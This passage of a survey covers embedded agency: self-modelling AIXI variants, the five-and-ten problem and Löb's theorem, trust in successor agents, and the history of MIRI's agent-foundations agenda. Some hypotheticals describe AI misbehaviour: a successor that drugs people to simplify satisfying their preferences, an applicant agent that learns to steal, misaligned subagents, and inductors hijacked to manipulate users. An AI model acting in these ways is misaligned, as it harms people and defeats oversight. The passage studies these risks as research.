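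Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI. One essential assumption is that Self-AIXI's hypotheses about itself include its actual policy. This is the grain of truth problem again, applied to the agent's hypotheses about itself instead of its opponents. Catt and colleagues did not show that their policy class satisfies this assumption. Wyeth and colleagues, and independently *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, later used reflective oracles to construct classes that do.

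An agent that forecasts its own choices can predict that it will choose badly. If Self-AIXI had seen small doses of the drug make it press buttons at random, it could expect to be right only a tenth of the time after a full dose, and it would refuse the drug. But it can learn this only from doses that leave it able to learn. Its beliefs about itself are also separate from its beliefs about the world, so it can't learn anything directly about its own policy from how other machines break down.

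### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, merges the two sets of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI also uses hypotheses of this form, but unlike the agents in this paper, it is not included in its own set of hypotheses.

Merging the hypotheses lets an agent learn about other agents from its own actions. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. In a universe with a second, unrelated agent of the same size, describing both takes about 2,000 bits. In a universe with two copies, it might take 1,010, because the description can refer to the same program twice. A prior that favours short programs therefore strongly favours universes in which agents resemble each other, so one agent's choice is evidence about what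 the others will do.

This can make cooperation worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma between two similar agents. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

| What the agent believes about the other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does | 1.5 | 2.5 |
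| Makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time | 2.7 | 1.3 |

In the first row, defecting is better by 1, as it would be for any fixed chance of cooperation. In the second row, the agent treats its own choice as evidence and cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever it expects the choices to match more than two thirds of the time. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way, and the paper argues that it is for an agent inside its own world.

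The paper's main agents use a reflective oracle. If a program with access to the same oracle can run their world, each agent's list of hypotheses contains the whole universe, including the agents themselves. The paper proves that, as a result, their predictions converge to the truth and their play approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others.

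The equilibrium is only subjective, which makes this result much weaker. An agent may believe that departing from its usual policy would be evidence that it lives in a universe with hardly any reward. It then never departs, so it never learns otherwise. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response. Convergence to such an equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate or do well. The paper needs further conditions to show that agents reach an equilibrium based on their actual similarities.

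The paper also introduces an alternative oracle, which answers questions only about the agent's own mixture, such as whether it gives the next bit a probability above p after a given history. The paper proves that such an oracle exists for every suitable prior. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't redistribute the probability of programs that never finish, so the mixture stays closer to Solomonoff's. However, for each bit of output, a program must fix how many questions it will ask before asking any. Exact planning can need infinitely many questions, so these agents can only plan approximately, although they can plan further ahead and more precisely over time. The new oracle also works for only one prior, while agents with different priors can share a reflective oracle. Nobody knows whether each prior has only one oracle of the new kind.

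The paper identifies self-modification as an open problem and does not explain how an agent could safely rewrite its own decision procedure or goals while staying true to the old ones. When planning, the agent with an unlimited horizon replaces its forecast of its own actions with the policy it is considering. It can therefore predict what it will do and still plan as if it will always do what is best, which would lead it to take the drug.

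The agents are incomputable, as are many of the universes they consider, and they must share an oracle, as reflective AIXIs must. A neural network that predicts actions and observations together, as current language-model agents do, has the same general form as these agents. But according to the paper, any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth, and it isn't known whether the benefits would then fade gradually or disappear.

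### Agents that are always smaller than their world

All these constructions enlarge the agent's hypotheses until the agent fits inside them. Some reinforcement learning researchers make the opposite assumption, that the world is bigger than the agent, and call it the big world hypothesis. Under this assumption, the agent may never be able to represent the best fixed policy, so it should keep adjusting an imperfect one. Infra-Bayesianism also does not require a hypothesis to describe the whole world, but its goal is still guarantees for agents that reason from hypotheses.

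Earlier studies imposed the limit directly, for instance by restricting an agent's memory, computing time or energy. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the agent's place in the world. The paper models the world as a computation that can run any program and whose parts all follow the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours.

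An agent in such a world consists of a finite region of cells that holds its internal state, plus cells for its inputs and outputs. The world's rule carries out the agent's computation. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if everything that affects the region from outside passes through the input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that sees only part of its environment. They thus recover the usual division between agent and environment as a special case, whereas AIXI's formula requires it as an assumption.

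The agent's capacity can't exceed what its region can store. A region of 20 cells has 2<sup>20</sup> states, or about a million, so if its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within about a million steps. A larger region can do more, but there will always be behaviour it can't produce, and the world around it is always larger.

Lewandowski and colleagues then ask what such an agent should aim for. They propose a quantity called interactivity:

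$$K(\text{future behaviour})-K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour})$$

K is again the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and in the second term the program may use the agent's past behaviour as input. An agent that always outputs 0 scores almost nothing, because its future is simple even without knowledge of its past. An agent that outputs coin tosses also scores almost nothing, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires a future that is complicated but largely predictable from the past. An agent's maximum score depends on its capacity.

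They propose that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, and call this a thesis because it is speculative. The definition gives some reason to doubt it. A machine that repeats a random pattern of 1,000 bits forever never adapts to anything, yet it scores about 1,000, because the pattern takes that many bits to describe and can be recovered completely from the past.

Since no program can compute K in general, the experiments use a substitute. An agent predicts its own future behaviour, and its score is how much lower its prediction errors are when it keeps learning than those of a copy of the predictor that has stopped. Repeating an old pattern no longer scores well, because a predictor that has already learned the pattern gains nothing by learning more. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this goal is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it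 does worse than it could have. The second result is nearly true by definition, because a predictor that stops learning makes the same errors as the copy and scores zero.

In Lewandowski and colleagues' test, the agent sees only its own actions, so it has to keep producing behaviour that is new to it but still learnable. Networks with many linear layers managed this, producing slowly changing waves. Their scores rose a lot with more layers and slightly with wider ones. Networks with the standard nonlinear units failed, and their actions showed no predictable structure. The test involves no outside world and no reward. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity can also learn reward-seeking behaviour, but have not shown this.

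## Choice and trust when an agent can reason about its own code

Suppose an agent had a hypothesis that correctly described its whole world, including its own program. To choose the best action, it would still need a function that gives an outcome for every action it could take, including those it won't take. AIXI gets this function from the Cartesian boundary, since its environments take actions as inputs. A world that contains the agent has no such input, because the agent's choice is a fact about that world.

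Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty using a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. The agent will take exactly one action. To compare it with the alternatives, someone has to describe a world in which a fixed program outputs something other than what it actually outputs. An action counterfactual is a description of what would follow from an action the agent doesn't take. If the agent's code determines its action, it is logically impossible, as well as false, that the agent acts differently.

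Ordinary probability doesn't help. If the agent is certain that it won't take an action, then

$$P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{action})=\frac{P(\text{outcome and action})}{P(\text{action})}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

A logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code always has this problem, because its action follows from the code. An agent with limited computing power has the same problem whenever it works out its choice before acting.

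A theorist can define values for the actions that an agent's policy never takes. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an agent that considers such an action infers that it must be in a different universe from the one it believed in, and uses a prior over universes to predict what follows. With a suitable prior, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. But the value of an untaken action then depends on which prior the theorist chooses.

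### The five-and-ten problem

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant show how an agent can go wrong in a very easy choice. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. The world U and the agent A are both programs:

```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5

A():  search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
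        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
      if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

The numbers x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. Quining, a standard programming trick, lets the agent's code refer to itself. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the 5. This is surprising because the agent receives exactly what it takes, so one would expect the search to find no proof with x greater than y, and the agent to take the 10.

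The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable" in a fixed system such as Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P.$$

If the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P itself.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system T proves □P → P, and add "not P" to its axioms. The larger system can prove that T has no proof of P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because T has no proof of P exactly when adding "not P" to T causes no contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, the larger system must therefore be inconsistent. So "not P" contradicts the axioms of T, which means that T proves P.

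For the agent, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search can reach.
2. The search finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, or another with x greater than y, so the agent returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. "A() = 10" is false. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows, so the second half of P is also true.
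5. P is therefore true if it is provable. Steps 1 to 4 use only the two programs' code, so the proof system can carry them out and prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Because the search is finite, the argument strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch published in 2016.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, but it contains no logical mistake. "If the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true because the agent doesn't take the 10, and "If the agent takes the 10, it gets 10" is true for the same reason. The agent acts as though the first sentence described what would happen if it took the 10, but a logical "if" doesn't describe that. More thinking doesn't help, since an agent whose search stops too early to find the proof takes the 10, while a more powerful one takes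 the 5.

The agent's code doesn't treat the two bills quite equally, because it takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. A fairer agent would search for proofs about what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take whichever action is better according to the first proof it finds. In this simple world it would take the 10, since the proof that each bill pays its own value is very short. But suppose the world performs a long calculation before paying, and the result provably makes no difference to the payment. A correct proof now has to account for the calculation, which makes it longer, while a spurious proof can skip the calculation and stay almost as short as before, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

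### Making the agent less sure of itself

The spurious proof relies on the agent proving that it won't take the 10. Under one repair, the chicken rule, the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. If the proof system is consistent, the agent never uses the rule, because taking the action would falsify the sentence it had just proved.

In the five-and-ten problem, the rule also blocks the spurious proof. The world's code implies that taking the 10 pays 10. A proof that taking the 10 pays 0 would therefore let the agent prove that it doesn't take the 10, and the rule would then make the agent take it. The agent's search for proofs that it doesn't take an action only has to be long enough to find this one. The repair works for agents that reason by proof about a world simple enough for them to prove what each action pays.

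Another proposal is that real agents can never be certain of their actions because hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason the same way within that 95%. The other action also becomes possible for the wrong reason, namely that the hardware might fail.

Suppose a robot takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case it goes right. The left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10, but the damage would later lower the robot's payoff by 100. Its expected payoff conditional on going right is therefore 10 − 100 = −90, so it goes left. Because the robot goes right only when damaged, going right remains a reliable sign of damage. The possibility of damage removes the division by zero, but the robot still makes the wrong choice.

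### Learning from random actions

Reinforcement learning has a more practical remedy, epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with at least a small probability ε. The robot would sometimes go right while healthy and learn that the path yields 10.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. Random actions can also do permanent damage in a world with traps.

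Even safe exploration can teach an agent the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. Suppose the job pays 10 and a theft adds 5 (these payoffs are invented).

| How the applicant comes to steal | Does the interviewer hire it? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never steals | yes | 10 |
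| Steals once, through random exploration | yes | 15 |
| Steals as its normal policy | no | 0 |

The interviewer can't foresee a random theft, or may not think a one-off anomaly matters. An applicant that learns from exploration therefore finds that stealing is worth 15 and honesty 10. That estimate is correct for unpredictable thefts, but once the applicant adopts stealing as its policy, its thefts are predictable and nobody hires it.

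### Replacing proofs with a logical inductor

A logical inductor can assign probabilities to statements about the agent that uses it before they are proved. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* applies this to a series of five-and-ten problems, one per day. Each day, the agent takes the bill with the higher expected payoff under the inductor's current probabilities.

With at least one logical inductor, this agent takes the 5 every time. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and spends it on conditional bets, which the market refunds if their condition is false. It bets that taking the 5 will pay 5 and that taking the 10 will pay less than 5. The agent takes the 5, so the bets on the 5 pay out as expected and the market refunds the bets on the 10. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. No other trader has enough money to push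 the prices back, and the bets on the 10 are never tested because the agent never takes it.

This doesn't show that every logical inductor fails. In the discussion of the post, one commenter proposed giving probability 1 to everything already proved and keeping the prices consistent with "and", "or" and "not". This solves the example, because the payoffs are easy to prove, but the inductor was meant to handle decisions whose payoffs the agent can't prove. Another commenter suggested adding traders who keep the price of every action above some minimum. But the wealthy trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, and a high price for that event doesn't guarantee that it will.

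Exploration makes the agent take the 10 on nearly all days, but the agent fails again if the payoff also depends on a prediction of its choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent keeps the bill it takes and also gets 100 times the probability that its own inductor assigned to it taking the 5. An agent that reliably took the 5 would get about 105 a day. But on any day the prediction is the same whether or not the agent is about to explore, so the 10 always turns out to be worth 5 more. The agent learns to take the 10, the prediction adjusts, and it ends up with about 10 a day. This is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about choices that someone else has predicted.

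For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Its random defections benefit it because the opponent can't foresee them, and it doesn't learn that regular defection will bring regular defection in return.

We lack the theory of logical counterfactuals that these cases require. Such a theory would describe how other programs would behave if a given program had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a perfect copy of the agent must do whatever the agent does, even if neither can physically affect the other. It is less clear what to assume about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

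### Do people have this problem?

People easily take the ten-dollar bill, and practical AI systems don't usually choose actions by searching for proofs about their own code. The whole problem might therefore seem to come from an odd way of building agents.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that they aren't worried about future machines getting stuck by working out their own actions. They use the case because it shows a confusion about what an action's consequences are, even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum.

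They also consider how people make this choice. Someone who knows they will take the 10 can imagine taking the 5 by ignoring their own mind and thinking only about the money. If they do think about themselves, they may reach an absurd conclusion, such as "I'd have to be blind!" This does no harm, because taking the 5 still looks worse. The formal agent, by contrast, can take the 5, know that it does, and have absurd expectations about the 10 that keep it from switching. People rarely seem to get stuck this way, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something nobody yet knows how to formalize.

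The right answer looks obvious to a reader partly because the reader is outside the problem. Asking which program would do best in place of A already divides the world into an agent and a slot for the agent, which restores the missing function from actions to outcomes. The agent has no such outside view of itself. Even if counterfactuals are just something agents invent, it would still be unclear how an agent should invent them.

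The reply shows a gap in the theory. It gives much less reason to expect that a machine will fail to pick up the larger bill, since a system that learns from trying both would pick the larger one. The practical risk is greater where others can predict the agent, because exploration then gives systematically wrong answers.

### Trusting a more capable successor

An agent that can change its own code or build other agents has to judge programs that will make later choices. For an agent inside its world, building a successor is little different from continuing to exist, because its future self is also part of the environment that its present actions affect.

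To check a successor by exact simulation, an agent must be larger than the successor. If the successor uses a trillion steps for each decision and its builder can run only a billion, the builder can't simulate even one decision. Soares and Fallenstein add that if an agent could work out everything its successor would do, the successor wouldn't be any smarter than the agent. Similarly, anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue.

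In their 2013 work on self-modifying agents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. Reasoning that respects the principle is called Vingean reflection. The agent has to trust that its successor will use its intelligence for the right goals, without knowing exactly what the successor will do. *Embedded Agency* compares this to planning a route through an unfamiliar city, where the traveller chooses the roads in advance and leaves each step to their later self.

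A logically omniscient agent can't represent trust in a successor whose actions it can't predict. If it knows that its successor will choose rationally, and rationality picks out one best policy, then it already knows that policy and every action in it. Simulation removes the difficulty in the same way, by making the successor predictable.

### The Löbian obstacle

To study the problem without exact prediction, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used agents that act only on proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a system T, that the action achieves a goal G. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same system but has more time to search for proofs. The agent knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b achieves G. To approve the successor, it needs to go one step further:

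$$\Box(b\text{ achieves }G)\;\rightarrow\;b\text{ achieves }G.$$

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that T already proves to achieve G. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a proof system being unable to trust itself except when it already knows the answer. Because of this limit, called the Löbian obstacle, the agent can't prove in general that its successor's proofs are reliable. It can only check them one at a time, which is what Vingean reflection was meant to avoid.

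A stronger formal system can justify trust in a weaker one. If an agent uses Peano arithmetic plus an axiom scheme saying that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses only Peano arithmetic. But that successor can't trust another agent that also uses Peano arithmetic. An agent that starts with ten such schemes, each saying that whatever the system below it proves is true, can hand over to a successor ten times, and each successor can prove less than the one before. Some systems come close to proving their own consistency. For any finite selection of its own axioms, ZFC, the standard theory of sets, can prove that the selection is consistent, but it can't prove that all its axioms together are consistent.

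Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". It recommends letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent judges particular conclusions instead of affirming in advance everything the second might conclude. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The restriction makes the problem easier, but it removes the general permission to act that made delegation useful.

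The obstacle also affects standard models of knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of them become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge. Löb's theorem follows from axiom K, the principle of necessitation, and the principle that whoever knows something knows that they know it. These models usually add that whatever an agent knows is true. By necessitation, the agent then knows, for every sentence, that if it knows the sentence, the sentence is true. Löb's theorem implies that it therefore knows every sentence, including false ones, which contradicts the assumption that whatever it knows is true. Models of belief fail in a similar way if they assume that an agent never believes a contradiction. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use a logic with this problem. The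 paper proposes two logics that avoid it.

### Trusting without a reason

An agent could avoid Löb's theorem by assuming that its later selves are reliable. Suppose its only goal is for someone to press a button at some point, and each day it can press the button or leave it to the next day's self. On Monday it trusts that Tuesday's self will make sure the button gets pressed, so waiting looks as good as pressing. Tuesday's self has the same reason to trust Wednesday's. If the agent waits whenever waiting looks good enough, nobody ever presses the button.

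This is the procrastination paradox. The agent's beliefs are false, but they never produce a contradiction, because after any number of days it may still be true that someone will press the button later. According to Demski and Garrabrant, a successful theory must avoid both this failure and the Löbian obstacle. The agent needs a reason to trust its later selves, but that reason can't be a proof that its own proofs are sound. By 2019, the known solutions covered only limited kinds of agents, such as satisficers, which accept any action they expect to be good enough rather than looking for the best one.

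Researchers disagree about whether probabilities remove the obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many of the problems carry over to early systems that combine logic with probability. Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Both can be right, because other paradoxes of self-reference may remain when Löb's theorem fails, and its failure doesn't show when trust is justified. Christiano and colleagues think a heuristic estimator could plausibly trust itself by changing its estimate when it learns that a good argument exists, before seeing the argument. They add that nobody can really investigate this until it is clearer how such an estimator would work.

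### Recent results on trust between an agent's selves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. One agent trusts another, in the paper's sense, if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it has no motive to change it later, so that it repeats over time like tiles across a floor. The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

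The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Suppose a robot considers rewiring itself with a soldering iron. It could instead pretend to solder, and from then on do everything that the rewired robot would have done. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, both plans are worth the same, so rewiring is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation, so no part of it has to trust another part whose choices it can't predict.

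An agent that chooses each response separately can have a good reason to modify itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory of the first choice in between. It gets 10 for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 = 4 for red and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for green. It therefore presses red, although it would get 10 if it had first rewired itself to press green every time.

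A tiling theorem for this agent has to rule out such failures of coordination. A first version assumes they don't happen, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption. A later version allows only modifications that change one response, and adds an assumption they name "faith in joint argmax". Roughly, the agent must expect that whatever action its later self finds best will turn out at least as well as any particular action it could force on that later self now. This is closer to Vingean trust, because the agent doesn't need to know which action that will be. However, much of the trust is still assumed, and Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches.

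*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an anonymous follow-up, argues that the theorem also relies on logical omniscience, because the agent must know how good its later choice will be without knowing what that choice will be. The follow-up replaces exact knowledge with estimates from a logical inductor. It claims that the agent's average incentive to modify itself then falls to zero over time, if its decisions are suitably independent of one another or it is required to explore. Its proofs should be treated as provisional. Even if they are correct, a result about the average allows rare exceptions. An agent that strongly wanted to rewrite itself on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would still have an average incentive that fell to zero, and one bad rewrite might end the guarantee.

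*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats Löb's theorem as ruling out full certification of a successor. It accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead, and argues that a self-improving system lacks a faithful model of how it processes inputs, makes errors and responds to its own modifications. A time limit would prevent endless procrastination, because the last self before the deadline can't leave pressing the button to a later one. But approximate trust weakens as successors build further successors. If each handover independently has a 99% chance of preserving the original goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred handovers.

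## How agent-foundations research came to centre on embedded agency

The main objections to unbounded models such as AIXI were in print by January 2015, before logical induction and reflective AIXI (both 2016) and before *Embedded Agency* first appeared as a series of online posts in late 2018. The later work brought better mathematical tools, traced the problems to a common cause, and added one problem that the earlier lists lacked.

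### What researchers had written by early 2015

MIRI turned to agent foundations in 2013, after several years of mainly building communities concerned with existential risk. By then, Yudkowsky had used the anvil to criticise AIXI. In a sequence of posts from 2013 and 2014, Bensinger generalised the criticism into the problem of naturalized induction. He wanted a reasoner to treat itself as "fully embedded in the world it's reasoning about".

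Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 technical agenda for MIRI starts from the same point. They write that an AI smarter than people would be "embedded within and computed by a complex universe", and they ask what should replace Solomonoff induction for such an agent.

One of their examples is a 2002 experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program instead used the circuit board's tracks as a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features its designers thought relevant.

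The agenda has six topics. Four concern how to design an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. The other two are error tolerance and value specification.

Besides naturalized induction, the topic of realistic world-models includes the problem of ontology identification. Suppose an agent's goal is to produce as much diamond as possible, and its designers have defined diamond as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the agent's best model of the world is a program that simulates quantum physics, the agent needs some way to tell which states of that program contain atoms, and the definition of diamond doesn't provide one.

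Error tolerance is mainly about corrigibility, which means that an AI lets its programmers correct it. A small version of the problem is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Value specification is the problem of how an agent could learn what people want.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems for the list that people could start on at once, that few others were studying, that would help with safety in particular, and that would be risky to leave to an early AI. The list did not rank dangers, and it left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many researchers were already working on it.

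They also argued that reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner is always done under logical uncertainty. They expected both naturalized induction and a theory of counterfactuals to depend on solving the problem of logical uncertainty.

In January 2015, MIRI's *New report* announced Soares's paper on realistic world-models, the fifth of six papers explaining the agenda. The paper's abstract begins with an agent that must reason about an environment larger than itself. By then, several years before *Embedded Agency* appeared, MIRI's researchers had already described agents that lack a clean boundary, are smaller than their world, and must reason about themselves and their successors.

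### From proofs to probabilities

The field's methods changed more than its diagnosis of the problem. Much of MIRI's early work used agents that act only on what they can prove. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, explains that this was for convenience, because logic was the main tool mathematicians had for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", and that he was happy to replace it when a better tool appeared.

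The replacement, logical induction, grew out of two papers from early 2016. One showed how to assign probabilities that respect logical relations between claims, and the other how to learn from patterns in how earlier claims turned out. Soares considered neither result very interesting alone. But the simplest methods for the two tasks turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

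In the same document, he describes the whole AI problem as one of logical uncertainty. Let f be a function that maps an AI's next action to how good the universe will be if the AI takes that action. The AI has to find an action for which f is large, although it can't compute f exactly. A theory of logical uncertainty would explain how to search for that action, and decision theory would explain which function f should be. This made two of the 2014 topics parts of one task, two years before the series of posts.

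MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that its researchers had switched from provability to probability and fixed points in decision theory, because most of the progress on Vingean reflection had come from those techniques. It gives logical inductors and reflective oracles as examples.

The update also reports that senior staff had come to expect human-level AI sooner, partly because AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had beaten top players without any major new idea. On average, researchers now thought it moderately more likely that such AI would arrive before 2035. They planned to explore new directions and keep that work private at least until late 2017, partly to avoid speeding up AI development.

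MIRI kept working on the 2014 problems through these changes. MIRI (2017) wrote in December that it was exploring new directions while continuing with agent foundations. It had announced a second agenda, on machine learning, a year earlier, but the *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* (2018) found that this had changed MIRI's published research less than the review's author expected.

### A new worry about induction

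One priority in the 2017 update did not fit well under any existing topic. Several researchers were studying how a procedure like Solomonoff induction could give rise to "misaligned subagents", meaning reasoners inside its hypotheses that have their own goals.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of a person who will think in a sealed room for a year and then write down an answer. To get the answer early, other people use an inductor to predict what the person will write from the data so far. This exposes them to the attack Kosoy credits to Christiano, because intelligent beings in one of the hypothesised universes could make the inductor predict a message that manipulates its users.

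Aliens could still mislead an inductor even if a solution to naturalized induction let it take into account that it is a physical device in a particular world. They could build many inductors of the same kind and feed them the same data, followed by a message of the aliens' choosing. If there were 999 such copies for each genuine inductor, an inductor that counted all of them equally would assign a probability of 99.9% to the aliens' message. The aliens wouldn't need simulations, since they could use real planets stocked with people.

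One possible repair gives more weight to inductors whose decisions affect more of the universe. An inductor would then have to know which parts of the universe matter before learning anything about the universe. The post expresses pessimism about this and reports that Christiano was pessimistic too.

### Alexei and Emmy

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (March 2018) contains the new grouping of problems. It originally called one category "naturalized world-models", which MIRI renamed "embedded world-models" in November. By then, Demski and Garrabrant had used two characters to explain the grouping in the posts that became *Embedded Agency*.

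AIXI is a good theory of how an agent like Alexei works. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and knows exactly how each would respond to any series of button presses. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

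Emmy is playing real life, and the world she acts on contains her. *Embedded Agency* gives four properties of agents like her:

- They have no well-defined input and output channels.
- They are smaller than their environment.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They are made of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

These properties are closely connected. For example, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts. A world much larger than the agent might also contain copies of it, which would make it unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

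Each property suggests a subproblem. In decision theory, the problem is how Emmy can choose without a function from actions to results. In embedded world-models, it is how she can learn about a world too big to fit in her head. Robust delegation is the problem of building a successor, or improving herself, without losing her original goals, and subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping her own parts from working against her.

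The table shows what became of the 2014 topics. The scores are MIRI's ratings of its own progress, from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), based on each year's most important result.

| Topic in the 2014 agenda | Place in the 2018 framework | Progress in 2015, 2016 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models (naturalized induction, ontology identification) | Embedded world-models | 5, 5, 2 for naturalized induction and logical uncertainty together |
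| Logical uncertainty | Embedded world-models | Included above |
| Decision theory | Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | Robust delegation | 3, 4, 4 |
| Error tolerance (corrigibility) | Robust delegation | 1, 1, 2 |
| Value specification (value learning) | Robust delegation | 1, 2, 1 |
| No equivalent | Subsystem alignment | Not rated |

MIRI estimated that it had made the most progress on the most mathematical topics. It had made much less progress on getting an AI to accept correction or learn human values, the topics most obviously connected to safety.

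MIRI itself points out that the new categories made its forecasts look better than they had been. For 2016, it had predicted a score of 1 for Vingean reflection and 3 each for error tolerance and value specification. The actual scores were 4, 1 and 2. The new categories group all three under robust delegation and count only the best result, so the forecast appears to be off by just one point, with a predicted score of 3 and an actual score of 4.

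### What the new grouping added

Demski and Garrabrant call their framework "largely a refactoring" of the 2014 problems and say they mainly changed the framing. The older agenda listed things that would be useful to understand for aligning AI, while their framework presents one central mystery about how agents can exist inside a world, with several ways to approach it. The two lists overlap because both came from asking which aspects of real-world optimization were most confusing.

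The regrouping also combined problems that had been treated separately. In 2014, an AI's trust in its successor was part of designing reliable agents, and people's trust in an AI came under two other headings. *Embedded Agency* treats both as one problem, robust delegation. The initial agent has to trust a far more intelligent successor, and the successor has to learn the goals of an agent that is less intelligent, is easy to manipulate, and may not describe the world in the same terms.

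This makes some dangers easier to see. For example, a successor that correctly learns to satisfy human preferences could make the job easier by giving people a drug that makes them want only more of the drug. Demski and Garrabrant think this pattern is general, and that whatever a system treats as the true source of value becomes a target for tampering.

Subsystem alignment is the only part with no counterpart among the six topics of 2014. Yet Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, lists parts "working at cross purposes" among the features of embedded agents that MIRI had been trying to understand since 2014. MIRI had described misaligned subagents as a relatively recent priority in its 2017 update. The 2018 account therefore makes the programme look more continuous than it was.

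### Optimizers inside the agent

An agent that divides up a task can create a conflict with its own parts. If an agent that builds houses starts a subprogram designed only to optimize the stairs, the subprogram may propose a design that is excellent for the stairs but ruins the house. Giving the subprogram the whole goal would solve this, but the agent would then just contain a second house-builder. A careful designer might be able to avoid such conflicts, since the designer knows which subprograms exist.

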